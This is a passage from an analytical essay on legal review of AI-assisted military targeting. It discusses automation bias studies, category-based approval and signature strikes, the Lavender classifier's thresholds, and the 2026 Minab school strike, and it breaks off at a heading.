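Commanders sometimes decided without a lawyer. Jones found that legal advisers were not always available at the lower and more forward levels of command. Even at a large headquarters, the lawyer might be in the shower or on the far side of the base when the decision came, or might have too many operations running at once to cover them all. Commanders also bypassed lawyers on purpose. During the Gulf War, an Air Force planner had a lawyer removed from the targeting cell after what Jones calls a "clash of personalities". Jones gives no figures for any of this, so it is impossible to say what share of dynamic strikes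 lawyers missed.

Faster software makes these old problems more common. General Mike Murray, who then led Army Futures Command, said in 2021 that a lawyer had always stood with him at the map when he made decisions. In a future war, he warned, "you're not going to have 30 seconds to stand around a mapboard". According to Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War*, neither Murray nor the speakers who followed him had an answer.

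Under the *Law of War Manual*, the time available affects which precautions are feasible, so an artillery unit under fire may shoot back on incomplete information as long as its commander judges in good faith. Ezekannagha argues that the law holds a unit to a higher standard when it is planning a strike or faces no immediate attack, because better checks are then feasible. Enemy shelling can leave a commander with 36 seconds, but so can a decision to work through 1,000 machine-generated targets in an hour, and many of those targets would still be there the next day. A commander who chose that pace has a much weaker claim that nothing more was feasible.

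### Would a hurried reviewer defer to the machine?

Critics fear that a person with seconds to decide will agree with the software. Witnesses at a September 2026 congressional hearing said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The usual explanation for such agreement is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Psychologists also describe the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Experiments with military participants have so far found less automation bias than the critics expected.

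Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had taken the same test in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then gave a right or wrong answer at random, and the participant could switch.

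In the easier rounds, where participants had enough information to check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. For trials in which it was wrong, the study's statistical model gives switching rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

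Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This is weak evidence of aversion to AI advice because they counted everyone who did not switch answers. Judging by the number of trials, that appears to include people whose first answer was already right.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments that tested a replica of a real targeting system on 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were averse to the algorithm, especially where many civilians might be harmed, and showed no sign of automation bias. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same study, which he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. He reports that participants were more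 willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, but that the gap disappeared when they received more detailed information.

Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on one study. The study measured how willing people were to approve targets, not how well they spotted bad ones. Detailed explanations may have helped participants judge the recommendations better, as the researchers conclude, but a fluent rationale that omits the deciding factor might persuade them just as easily.

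In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 officer cadets in Australia each watch 12 video clips. In every clip, a stranger carrying an object such as a rifle or a camera approached friendly troops, and the cadets had to shoot or hold fire. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions, though with so few participants the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The researchers suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes and gave the labels little weight.

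A lawyer reading a target package usually cannot check the target directly. An experiment with participants not drawn from the military shows how a machine's advice can sway people who cannot check. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people eight images for less than a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. They then showed one image again without its symbol and asked which it had been. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, close to chance. Those who reversed their answer had been less sure of it than those who kept theirs.

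Differences in the participants and tasks could explain part of the contrast with the military studies. Still, the results fit the simple explanation that people resist a machine when they have their own view and defer to it when they have little to go on. If that is right, a short review is dangerous mainly because the lawyer has no time to form a view before seeing the software's output.

None of these experiments tested lawyers or had people approve dozens of targets in a shift. The officer who described spending 20 seconds on each Lavender target said he approved that many. The West Point study also could not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software raised no alert. For example, a lawyer might not notice that a school is missing from the file.

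### Ways to make time

More lawyers would improve the legal advice, but a commander who personally approves every target would have no time to read it. The Israeli department grew sharply in wartime by calling up reservists, and 63 lawyers for 1,000 targets a day is a plausible number. At that rate, though, the commander has 86 seconds per target, however many lawyers have reviewed it, unless someone else makes some of the decisions.

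Commanders could instead sort targets by risk and give lawyers more time for the hard ones. Suppose that 800 of a day's 1,000 targets are tanks, guns and radars in open country and that 200 are buildings near civilians. If the easy ones take three minutes each and the hard ones an hour, the total is 14,400 minutes, which is exactly what ten lawyers on duty around the clock could work. The weakness is that someone has to judge which targets are near civilians before a lawyer has studied them, so a school that the database still lists as a barracks would go into the three-minute pile. Automated checks could do some of the sorting, but they make errors too.

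Under the *Law of War Manual*, subordinates may make proportionality decisions unless the commander directs otherwise, so commanders can also delegate these decisions. Ezekannagha thinks that the better information from systems like Maven may justify more delegation, though she warns against handing decisions to whoever is running the software. Delegation lets more people decide, but it moves decisions towards the levels where Jones found that lawyers were not always available. A commander might make up for that by having lawyers approve categories of target in advance, though they would then be reviewing categories rather than individual targets.

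Ezekannagha's proposals mostly concern maintenance. She wants units to check the software's databases and settings on a schedule, name the people responsible at each level, and specify who may change things like the no-strike list or the rules for estimating civilian harm. These steps would make a short review safer because fewer errors would reach it. But they take staff time, and a unit in heavy fighting may well skip them.

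The remaining option is to strike more slowly. Shereshevsky points out that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and that armies used to leave many alone partly because they could not find or hit them all. With the legal scholar Yuval Shany, he argues that software removes this limit and so allows much greater destruction without breaking the law. They consider presuming a software-assisted strike unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. Either rule would shorten the list lawyers must review, but Shereshevsky concedes that states would have to agree on what counts as high value, and that an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

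Slowing down also has military disadvantages. A rocket launcher left alone for an hour may fire in that time, and many officers believe that the side that decides faster wins. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that how fast to "run with scissors" is partly a choice, and that the present American approach is to sprint. For a fixed target such as the workshop, a day's delay would usually do little harm. The corps also saved 12 hours in passing on a target's details, and commanders could use some of that time for a longer review.

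### Do large wars need the same review?

Two US Army lawyers, Lieutenant General Charles Pede and Colonel Peter Hayden, have argued that the problem lies partly in what people now expect of a review. In 2021, when Pede was the Army's top lawyer, they warned that habits from counterterrorism would not suit a war against a large army. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes Pede as complaining that commanders and lawyers had lived on "a constant diet" of restrictive rules of engagement for nearly 20 years. In his view, officers had come to mistake a stricter policy for the law of war. In 2013, for example, the Obama administration required near-certainty that no civilian would be harmed before a drone strike outside areas of active hostilities, a standard the law of war does not impose. An officer who thinks it does may hesitate when a tank column is approaching, and may ask for a legal review that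 the law does not demand.

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a targeting system built for counterinsurgency is unlikely to be useful against an opponent such as China. Pentagon officials, by contrast, described their plan for reducing civilian harm as "scalable" to a large conflict.

Several retired military lawyers defended close legal advice in 2025, after the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed top service lawyers and spoke of "roadblocks". They were answering Hegseth, but their replies also bear on Pede and Hayden's argument. Charles Dunlap, a former deputy head of the Air Force's lawyers, said that lawyers only advise on rules of engagement, while civilian and military leaders decide them. On that view, leaders who find the rules too strict can loosen them without cutting back the lawyers' work. Richard Harding, a former head of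 the Air Force's lawyers, said that a lawyer who speaks up when the law forbids something is not a roadblock, because "it's legal compliance".

Pede and Hayden are right that policy and law differ, and dropping a policy requirement does save time. Their argument works best for targets that are plainly military. Ezekannagha notes that an enemy's artillery is always a military objective, so the lawyer can go straight to where it is and who is nearby. Dropping a policy requirement saves much less time on buildings in cities. Even in the largest war, a lawyer reviewing a metal workshop on a residential street would have to ask whether it makes rocket parts, what the evidence is, and who is in the homes next door.

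## Can lawyers approve criteria instead of individual targets?

Lawyers routinely approve criteria. When a legal adviser clears rules of engagement before a campaign, that approval covers thousands of decisions that soldiers will later make without consulting anyone. Approving criteria in advance works for some of the legal questions a strike raises, but not for those that depend on facts nobody can know until shortly before the strike. Software that scores targets makes it harder to tell which kind of question the lawyer has answered.

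### Kinds of advance approval

The broadest kind of approval covers a whole group of people. Under American rules of engagement, an authorized commander can declare an enemy force hostile. Troops may then attack its members once they have positively identified them, even if they are doing nothing threatening, though the wounded and those who surrender remain protected. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, calls this collective legal qualification. Lawyers help decide whether troops may attack a class of people, and others later decide who belongs to it.

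Rules of engagement can do the same for objects by listing types such as ammunition stores, rocket launchers or command posts. They can also specify which weapons a unit may use in a city and how senior an officer must be to approve a strike.

Commanders can also set a standing limit on expected civilian deaths. The American version, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, set the highest number of civilian casualties that a given decision-maker could risk in one strike (Adams 2017). Strikes that risked more went to the highest levels of government, which could take days when the operators had minutes. Abraham quotes General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, as saying that the value would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden and was typically zero for a low-level commander. The Pentagon dropped the value from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense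 Daily.

A limit of this kind only determines who may approve a strike. Suppose the limit is five civilian deaths and planners expect a strike on the metal workshop to kill four neighbours. The officer on duty may decide without asking a superior, but must still judge whether four deaths would be excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying the workshop. If planners expected eight deaths, the officer would have to ask a superior, though the strike might still be lawful.

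### What has to wait for the strike

Lawyers can apply much of the law before anyone identifies a specific target. They can decide that a building where an armed group makes rockets is a military objective for as long as the group makes them there, that a particular bomb is lawful for use in towns, and that only a colonel may approve a strike near a school.

A lawyer who has approved "rocket workshops" as a type of target has not decided whether a particular workshop belongs on the list. That depends on the address and the date, because the workshop may no longer make rockets.

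Proportionality is the hardest question to settle in advance, because the expected harm and the expected advantage both change from one attack to the next. Chatham House (2018) describes the test as identifying the civilian harm, giving it a weight, and balancing that against the weight of the military advantage. Commanders can prepare this method beforehand, as the think tank recommends, but they cannot decide the result. Killing a rocket crew an hour before it fires on a town may bring a far greater advantage than killing one of its members at home a month later, even if the same number of civilians would die. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, made the point in The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024): "You can't just set a tolerable number for a category of targets" and call every strike within it proportionate.

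Precautions also depend on the day, because someone has to find out which bombs are available and who is in the street.

Approving criteria in advance carries its own legal duty. Wolf argues that the Article 57 duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies at every stage where a mistake could lead to an attack on a civilian, including when deciding which classes of people to attack and choosing the features by which soldiers or software will recognise them. Care at these early stages matters a great deal because an error in a criterion recurs in every strike that relies on it, rather than endangering one building as an error in a single target package does.

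### Signature strikes

The United States relied heavily on approval by category in its drone campaigns in places such as Pakistan and Yemen. Most of the attacks were signature strikes, which Heller (2013), in *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, describes as strikes on groups of men who show characteristics associated with terrorist activity but whose identities are unknown.

Heller, a legal scholar, set out two tests for signature strikes in a lecture that the UCLA International Institute (2013) summarised. The signature must be legally sufficient, meaning the law would allow an attack on anyone who fits it. There must also be enough evidence that the people the drone is targeting do fit it. Lawyers can judge a signature once, but someone has to judge the evidence for each strike.

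Heller examined some of the 14 or more signatures the United States was using. He accepted transporting weapons but not merely being armed, because nearly all men in Yemen were armed. He also accepted known al-Qaeda compounds, but accepted compounds that mainly served civilians only while the group was using them for military purposes. He rejected three signatures: being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity, associating with known militants, and travelling in a truck with other armed men in territory al-Qaeda controlled. His view of "facilitating" terrorism depended on what officials meant by it. Supplying ammunition during fighting would qualify, but supplying food or lodging would not.

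The evidence for signature strikes was often thin. Heller pointed out that the strikes mainly hit low- and middle-level militants, who were unlikely to be investigated in detail, and that the most controversial ones took place where the United States had few informants or intercepts. The government did not publish its signatures or evidence, so outsiders could not check how its lawyers had applied either test.

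American strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs, which began in September 2025, rest on an even looser category. Lawfare cites a notice to Congress in which President Trump "determined" that drug-smuggling cartels were non-state armed groups at war with the United States. The Intercept (2025) reported that Representative Sara Jacobs said after a briefing that officials had told lawmakers they did not need to identify the people on board, only to show a connection to a listed group. According to The Week's *Pentagon unable to name boat strike casualties*, the connection could be "as much as three hops away". If a hop means a personal contact, that would include someone whose friend's friend knows a member.

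Many experts deny that the strikes are lawful. Ceder (2026), in *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*, reported that the dispute was continuing when American forces killed six people on another boat on 30 November 2026. Even if the law of war applied, a lawyer would need to know what makes someone a member of one of these groups, and Just Security lists this among the questions Congress should ask the administration. Turse (2026), in *Total Whitewash*, reported that the Pentagon had counted no civilians among the dead. If the Pentagon's category includes everyone on board, that count may follow from the definition.

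### The order of 7 October 2023

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas attack began, the Israeli military's leadership issued an order that widened its targeting criteria for the war. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, describes the order. The reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped vet, approve or strike targets, and verified the orders with officers familiar with them.

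The order allowed mid-ranking officers to attack thousands of people and sites that had not been priorities before, including the lowest-ranking fighters, and to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk five deaths, and only rarely ten or more. Israeli protocols had four risk levels, which allowed zero, up to five, up to ten or up to 20 civilian deaths, and the order made the highest level standard. Officers needed a senior commander's permission only near sensitive places such as schools and clinics.

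Several further orders followed:

- On 8 October, the high command allowed its strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total.
- Two days later, it removed that daily limit.
- On 5 November, it required special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking fighter who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry.
- By late January 2024, officers needed special permission for nearly all strikes of that size, except those against the most senior Hamas commanders.

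Kingsley illustrates the effect with the case of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In 2014 the air force telephoned his neighbours twice and then dropped a small warning projectile on the roof of the house. Everyone got out. On 10 October 2023 it attacked without warning and killed him and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old baby, according to his brother.

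The lawyers' role in this is only partly known. Kingsley reports that a group of officers, often including a lawyer, reviews individual attack plans, but does not report whether any lawyer reviewed the order itself. An intelligence officer whom Abraham calls A. said that the army's international law department had never before given such "sweeping approval" for so many civilian deaths. A. worked in a target operations room, not in the legal department, so the remark is evidence of what officers there believed the lawyers had approved. The Guardian's sources said that in earlier wars a legal adviser had signed off on the decision to treat a particular person as a target, and that the army greatly accelerated this process after 7 October. If both accounts are right, lawyers had gone from approving individual people as targets to approving a class of people.

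The IDF denies this and states in its published explanation that its procedures "do not permit carrying out strikes on a category basis", and that each strike requires its own assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm. It told the New York Times that its rules had changed in an unprecedented war and that its methods had remained lawful.

The order and the denial are compatible if 20 was the most civilian deaths an officer could approve, like the American cut-off value, and officers still weighed each strike below that limit. Abraham's sources said the limit applied to all suspected junior militants without officers weighing each strike, and A. said that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist". Even on the military's account, anyone who accepted the limit as lawful accepted that 20 civilian deaths could be proportionate to one low-ranking fighter in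 at least some cases. An international lawyer at the US State Department told The Guardian that even 15 seemed extreme for such a target.

A limit also fails if the estimate of how many people are present is wrong. Kingsley found that officers often estimated how many people were in a building from mobile phone activity across the surrounding neighbourhood, and that hours could pass between the estimate and the strike. On 16 November 2023 Israel hit a house in a largely emptied district on the edge of Gaza City, where this method would have suggested a handful of people. Two survivors said that 52 people had been inside and that at least 42 died.

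### Weighing the whole operation

There is a serious argument that a commander need not weigh each strike alone. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I, it declared that the relevant military advantage is that expected from the attack as a whole, and not only from isolated parts of it. Several other NATO members made similar declarations, and the statute of the International Criminal Court refers to the "overall" military advantage. Killing one junior fighter at home may achieve very little, but on this view the strike contributes to a larger advantage if killing several thousand in a fortnight might cripple a force before a ground invasion. A lawyer could then approve the operation once, with its criteria and limits, and leave the individual strikes to the officers carrying it out.

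The argument for judging several strikes together as one attack is strongest when the strikes are coordinated, as in a raid where some aircraft bomb a radar so that others can reach an airfield. Bombing the radar makes little sense on its own. The argument is much weaker for a campaign of separate strikes over many weeks. If the whole campaign counts as one attack, that attack is hard to distinguish from the war itself, and almost any strike could look proportionate to winning the war.

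A commander who counts the military advantage of a whole operation must also count its total civilian harm. A thousand strikes that each kill 20 civilians kill 20,000. Israel's cap of 500 civilians a day at least produced a running total, and would have allowed 25 strikes a day if each reached the limit of 20. Military officials told the New York Times that they had meant the cap to restrain the number of strikes, while Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, warned that officers might read it as a quota. After the cap was removed, there was no daily total, and Kingsley reports that reviews after strikes rarely tried to count the civilian dead. Without such a count, nobody could have weighed the whole operation's harm against its advantage.

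The Israeli military does not rely on this argument in its own account, which requires an assessment of "each specific strike".

### How a legal criterion becomes a score

The class of people in the Israeli order was legally ordinary. Israel's procedures treat members of an organised armed group as lawful targets, and so does American practice when a commander declares a group hostile. But software can detect only things like phones, addresses and chat groups, not membership itself.

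Wolf distinguishes the features that make someone a lawful target, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group, from proxies that tend to accompany them. A uniform is a proxy, because soldiers are lawful targets for belonging to the enemy's forces and a uniform is good evidence that they do. When fighters wear no uniform, a classifier has only weak signs to combine. Sharing a chat group with a known militant, a sign that an Israeli intelligence commander proposed for such a system, resembles the "associating with known militants" that Heller rejected as a signature. Several weak signs together can still be strong evidence. In one of Wolf's illustrations, a person who shows all ten signs has a 90 per cent chance of belonging to the group, and a person who shows nine may have an 80 or 75 per cent chance.

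When the legal wording is turned into a list of names, people make choices that determine who counts as a member. They choose the examples the software learns from. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the examples included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. They also choose the threshold score. B., the officer who spent 20 seconds on each name, said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". B. also said that a broader definition brought in police officers and civil defence workers.

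At its peak the system marked 37,000 people. The Guardian gives pre-war estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 for Hamas's military wing, while Schmitt, in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), estimates 30,000 to 40,000, with a few thousand more in Islamic Jihad. The length of the list therefore proves little about whether the people on it belonged to these groups.

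To see the effect of a lower threshold, suppose that a classifier scores a million adults, 20,000 of whom belong to an armed group, and that lawyers have approved attacks on "members of the group's armed wing".

| Threshold | Names on the list | Members | Civilians listed by mistake | Members missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 11,000 |
| 80 | 16,000 | 12,600 | 3,400 (21%) | 7,400 |
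| 70 | 26,000 | 15,600 | 10,400 (40%) | 4,400 |

Lowering the threshold does not change the wording that the lawyers approved, but it adds civilians to the list. Lowering it from 90 to 80 adds 6,000 names, of which 2,400 belong to civilians. Lowering it again to 70 adds another 10,000, of which 7,000 belong to civilians.

Any accuracy figure the lawyers heard at the start no longer applies once the threshold is lowered. Abraham's sources said the army authorised sweeping use of Lavender after checking several hundred of its selections and finding 90 per cent correct. A check of the invented list at a threshold of 90 would also find 90 per cent correct, but only 30 per cent of the names added by lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 are correct.

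Lowering the threshold also affects proportionality. Suppose a standing limit allows ten civilian deaths for one junior fighter and every strike reaches that limit. With the threshold at 90, the army would kill about 11 civilians for each real fighter. Among the names added by lowering the threshold from 80 to 70, it would kill about 36, because seven in ten strikes would target someone who was not a fighter.

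### Who should approve a lower threshold?

Wolf leaves the choice of threshold to the commander, who has to weigh the civilians a lower threshold would put on the list against the fighters a higher one would miss. Military need is a legitimate factor, since the law requires only feasible precautions. If the group were about to overrun a town, missing 11,000 of its fighters would matter far more than on a quiet front. B. gave a much weaker reason, a shortage of targets on a particular day.

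Quite junior people reportedly made such decisions in Gaza. One of Abraham's sources said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to a system that tracked targets to their homes, "totally of my own accord". He later said that this seemed a serious decision, and that such decisions were not made at high levels.

The legal importance of the threshold depends on the checks that follow it. Under the IDF's stated procedure, an analyst assesses each person independently, so a threshold would determine only whose file the analyst opens. In the invented example, analysts who caught nine in ten of the mistakes at a threshold of 70 would leave 1,040 civilians on the list, about as many as an unchecked list at 90. Checking the names would take 13,000 hours at half an hour each. At B.'s 20 seconds each, it would take about 144 hours, and whoever set the threshold would in effect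 be deciding who is a member. That person would be applying the law of war, with or without legal training.

A change of threshold should therefore get the same treatment as a change to the rules of engagement, with a lawyer's review and a senior commander's signature. The lawyer could do little with the number 80 without knowing how often the system wrongly marks civilians. Wolf's first precaution is measuring that rate, because without it nobody can judge whether a further safeguard is worth the military advantage it would sacrifice. He thinks that using the system might amount to an indiscriminate attack if the rate were extremely high and people did not correct the errors. The lawyer should ask for the rate among the names that the change would add, since an average for the whole list hides it.

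No single score would be right for every case. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, describe a tendency to treat the certainty the law requires as a fixed threshold. In a later article for the Lieber Institute, Schmitt treats the legal standard, reasonable grounds to believe that a target is lawful, as dependent on the situation. Soldiers can verify a rocket launcher very quickly, but they need to do far more before attacking a person who is not fighting at the time.

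If thresholds change too often for a lawyer to review each change, lawyers could approve a range of thresholds, with a measured error rate at its lower end, and require a new review before anyone goes below it. They would also need to repeat the review when engineers retrain the software or when the population's behaviour changes. After an evacuation order, for example, hundreds of thousands of civilians may change address within days. If frequent moves raise a person's score, many of them could cross the threshold even if it stayed the same.

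## How far do lawyers rely on the intelligence they are given?

Intelligence officers, rather than lawyers, usually determine what a place is and who uses it, and the lawyer applies the law to what they report. If a fact in the file is false, a strike can hit the wrong building even when the lawyer has approved sound criteria and an officer has applied them faithfully.

### Why lawyers leave the facts to others

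For the metal workshop, an analyst would report that the building makes rocket parts, attach the evidence and say how confident the intelligence staff are. The lawyer would then ask whether the law permits an attack on such a building. That question is fairly easy, and most of the doubt is about the analyst's report.

Lawyers have good reasons to rely on analysts' judgment of the intelligence. Analysts train to read satellite images and judge informants, and a lawyer who overruled them on whether a shape in a photograph was a rocket motor would usually be wrong. Agencies also restrict who can know how they obtained a report, so a lawyer may have clearance to read it but not to learn who supplied it. A lawyer with 14 minutes for a target also cannot repeat a week of an analyst's work.

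The JUSTICE article says Israeli advisers check the facts as well as the law. Even lawyers who do so can usually only question the analyst, much as a judge questions an expert witness without repeating the expert's tests.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the lawyer's opinion is conditional. It amounts to "if this building makes rocket parts, the law permits the attack", and a busy commander may remember only the second half. If the workshop had closed a year ago and a family had moved in, the lawyer's reasoning could be faultless and the target would still be a home. The estimate of civilian harm would also be wrong, because staff would have assumed the building was empty at night.

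### The reasonable commander

The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decided, even if they got some facts wrong. An early and much-cited case is that of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated the far north of Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of the charge over this destruction because the danger had looked real to him at the time, though he may have misjudged it.

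Later versions of the standard also require commanders to use their information well. In its 2003 judgment on the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia assessed whether an attack was disproportionate by asking what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. A commander who sincerely thinks a building is a barracks therefore fails the test if a sensible officer with the same time and resources would have checked and found a school.

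Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake about the target makes a strike lawful. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, says the target must actually be a military objective. On that view, an attack aimed at a civilian building breaks the law whatever the attacker believed, and a reasonable mistake only reduces the blame. The analysis adds that the United States treats an attack as lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful. A careless belief does not make the strike lawful on either view, and failing to verify the target is a separate breach of Article 57.

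### When a lawyer should doubt an assessment

No treaty article specifies when a legal adviser must question an intelligence assessment. An analysis in Just Security argues that targeting officers, operational lawyers and the commander all share responsibility for verifying a target, even when another agency supplied the data. In practice, a lawyer has to recognise the signs that an assessment may be wrong.

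A record's age is one sign that it may be wrong, though its importance depends on how quickly that kind of place changes. A ten-year-old record of a bridge is probably still right, while a record of a rented workshop may be out of date within months. Even slow change matters on a long list. If 1% of buildings change use each year, about 10 on a list of 1,000 will have changed after one year and about 96 after ten, and a lawyer could not tell from the files which ones.

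Lawyers also have reason to ask questions when the intelligence relies on a single source. They can easily miss this because several documents may repeat one record, as with the engineer's phone.

A lawyer should also question an assessment that conflicts with public information, such as a map that shows a clinic at the address. Military staff may be too quick to dismiss such conflicts. Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School* draws on a 2020 study of more than 200 American military investigations into civilian harm. The study found that the military was highly sceptical of outside information, including from the press and aid groups, and frequently relied on flawed or outdated internal records.

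The lawyers Craig Jones interviewed trusted the intelligence on planned targets more than on dynamic ones. This makes sense, because staff have had months to collect evidence on a planned target and several people have looked at the file. But much of that evidence may be years old, whereas a drone crew following a rocket launcher can at least see what the launcher is doing now. Lawyers may therefore be least suspicious where old records do the most harm. The school at Minab appears to have been a planned target.

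### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, which was a lawful target. A preliminary American military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible.

The school building had once been part of the base. According to Just Security's analysis, the Iranians separated it between 2013 and 2016 by putting up a fence, removing the watchtowers, opening three public entrances, painting a sports field on the asphalt and decorating the walls in blue and pink. The school also had an online presence for years. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies target data to American commands, still classified the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly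 used that classification to set the coordinates for the strike, without checking it against current images or intelligence.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, says that an analyst flagged the change in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the warning never reached commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting the database. The database, which dates from the 1980s, still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

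The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the images used were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, several years after the building became a school, and re-examining them might have revealed the mistake. The classification was older than the images, so a lawyer who asked only for the date of the latest image or review could have been reassured. It would be more useful to ask when someone last decided what the building was, and on what evidence.

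A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, and ruled out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door, according to the Associated Press report in Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The US State Department rejected its findings.

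Reported death tolls differ:

- Iranian state media reported 168 dead, most of them children.
- Just Security's analysis, from March, gave at least 165 schoolchildren, teachers and parents.
- The United Nations mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Press reports also give a lower figure of about 120, which counts only the children. Nobody has published a final count that would explain the remaining gap. Accounts also differ on whether two or three missiles hit the school.

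### Was the mistake reasonable?

The commander's best defence is that nobody at Central Command could have acted on a note in a tool that had no link to the target database. One wrong entry among thousands also does not prove that the whole system was careless. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating target information, but that failures in a small number of cases do not necessarily show that precautions were generally inadequate.

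That defence is weak for Minab, because planners could have found the school in commercial satellite images or public mapping data without the analyst's note. The target was a fixed building in a place the United States could photograph, and no enemy fire forced planners to decide within seconds. Just Security's analysis finds the use of such old data hard to reconcile with a duty to do everything feasible.

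The military also had reason to distrust its records. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners reportedly relied on an outdated map. According to The Decoder, some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office reported long-standing deficiencies in the database system. A commander who knows that a database is often out of date has less excuse for relying on an unchecked entry.

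### The legal review of the target

American doctrine puts a judge advocate at each level of command involved in targeting, and Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, so a lawyer probably saw this one. The Pentagon has not published what the lawyer saw or advised. The lawyer may have reviewed the school building on its own or, perhaps more likely, a single entry for a naval base with several buildings. It is also unclear whether the file gave the date of the classification or whether the lawyer asked for it.

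Just Security's analysis argues that the failure was systemic rather than individual, because a legal review based on the agency's classification would not have exposed the error. That is right about a lawyer who simply applied the law to the classification. A lawyer who asked when anyone had last confirmed that each building belonged to the base might have prompted an analyst to look at the images. Lawyers had little reason to ask, though, because a Revolutionary Guard naval base looks like a clearly lawful target.

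The lawyer may also have assumed that the intelligence agencies had vetted the target, a step that American doctrine leaves optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. It is unclear whether Central Command asked for vetting. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

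### Did AI play a part?

The original mistake was human, since people classified the building and nobody corrected the entry after it became a school. The dispute is over what happened to that entry once it reached the Maven Smart System. Soon after the strike, investigators were reportedly considering whether the cause was human failure, AI-assisted mapping software or both, and officials said an AI error was unlikely.

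Later reports describe a larger role for the software. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven's recommended targets for the first day included the school, still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard site. They said some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Bloomberg's account is consistent with that, because it describes Maven as informing a human decision.

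These accounts do not show that the school would have survived without Maven. The wrong entry was in the official database, and staff working by hand could have copied it into a target list just as easily. Staff had already reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. But Bloomberg's sources also said that Maven had cut the work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, which may leave less chance for someone to open an image and notice a playground.

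Bloomberg also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, and linked this partly to staff cuts. These specialists might also have questioned the site's classification, before or after the lawyer reviewed it.

### The investigation

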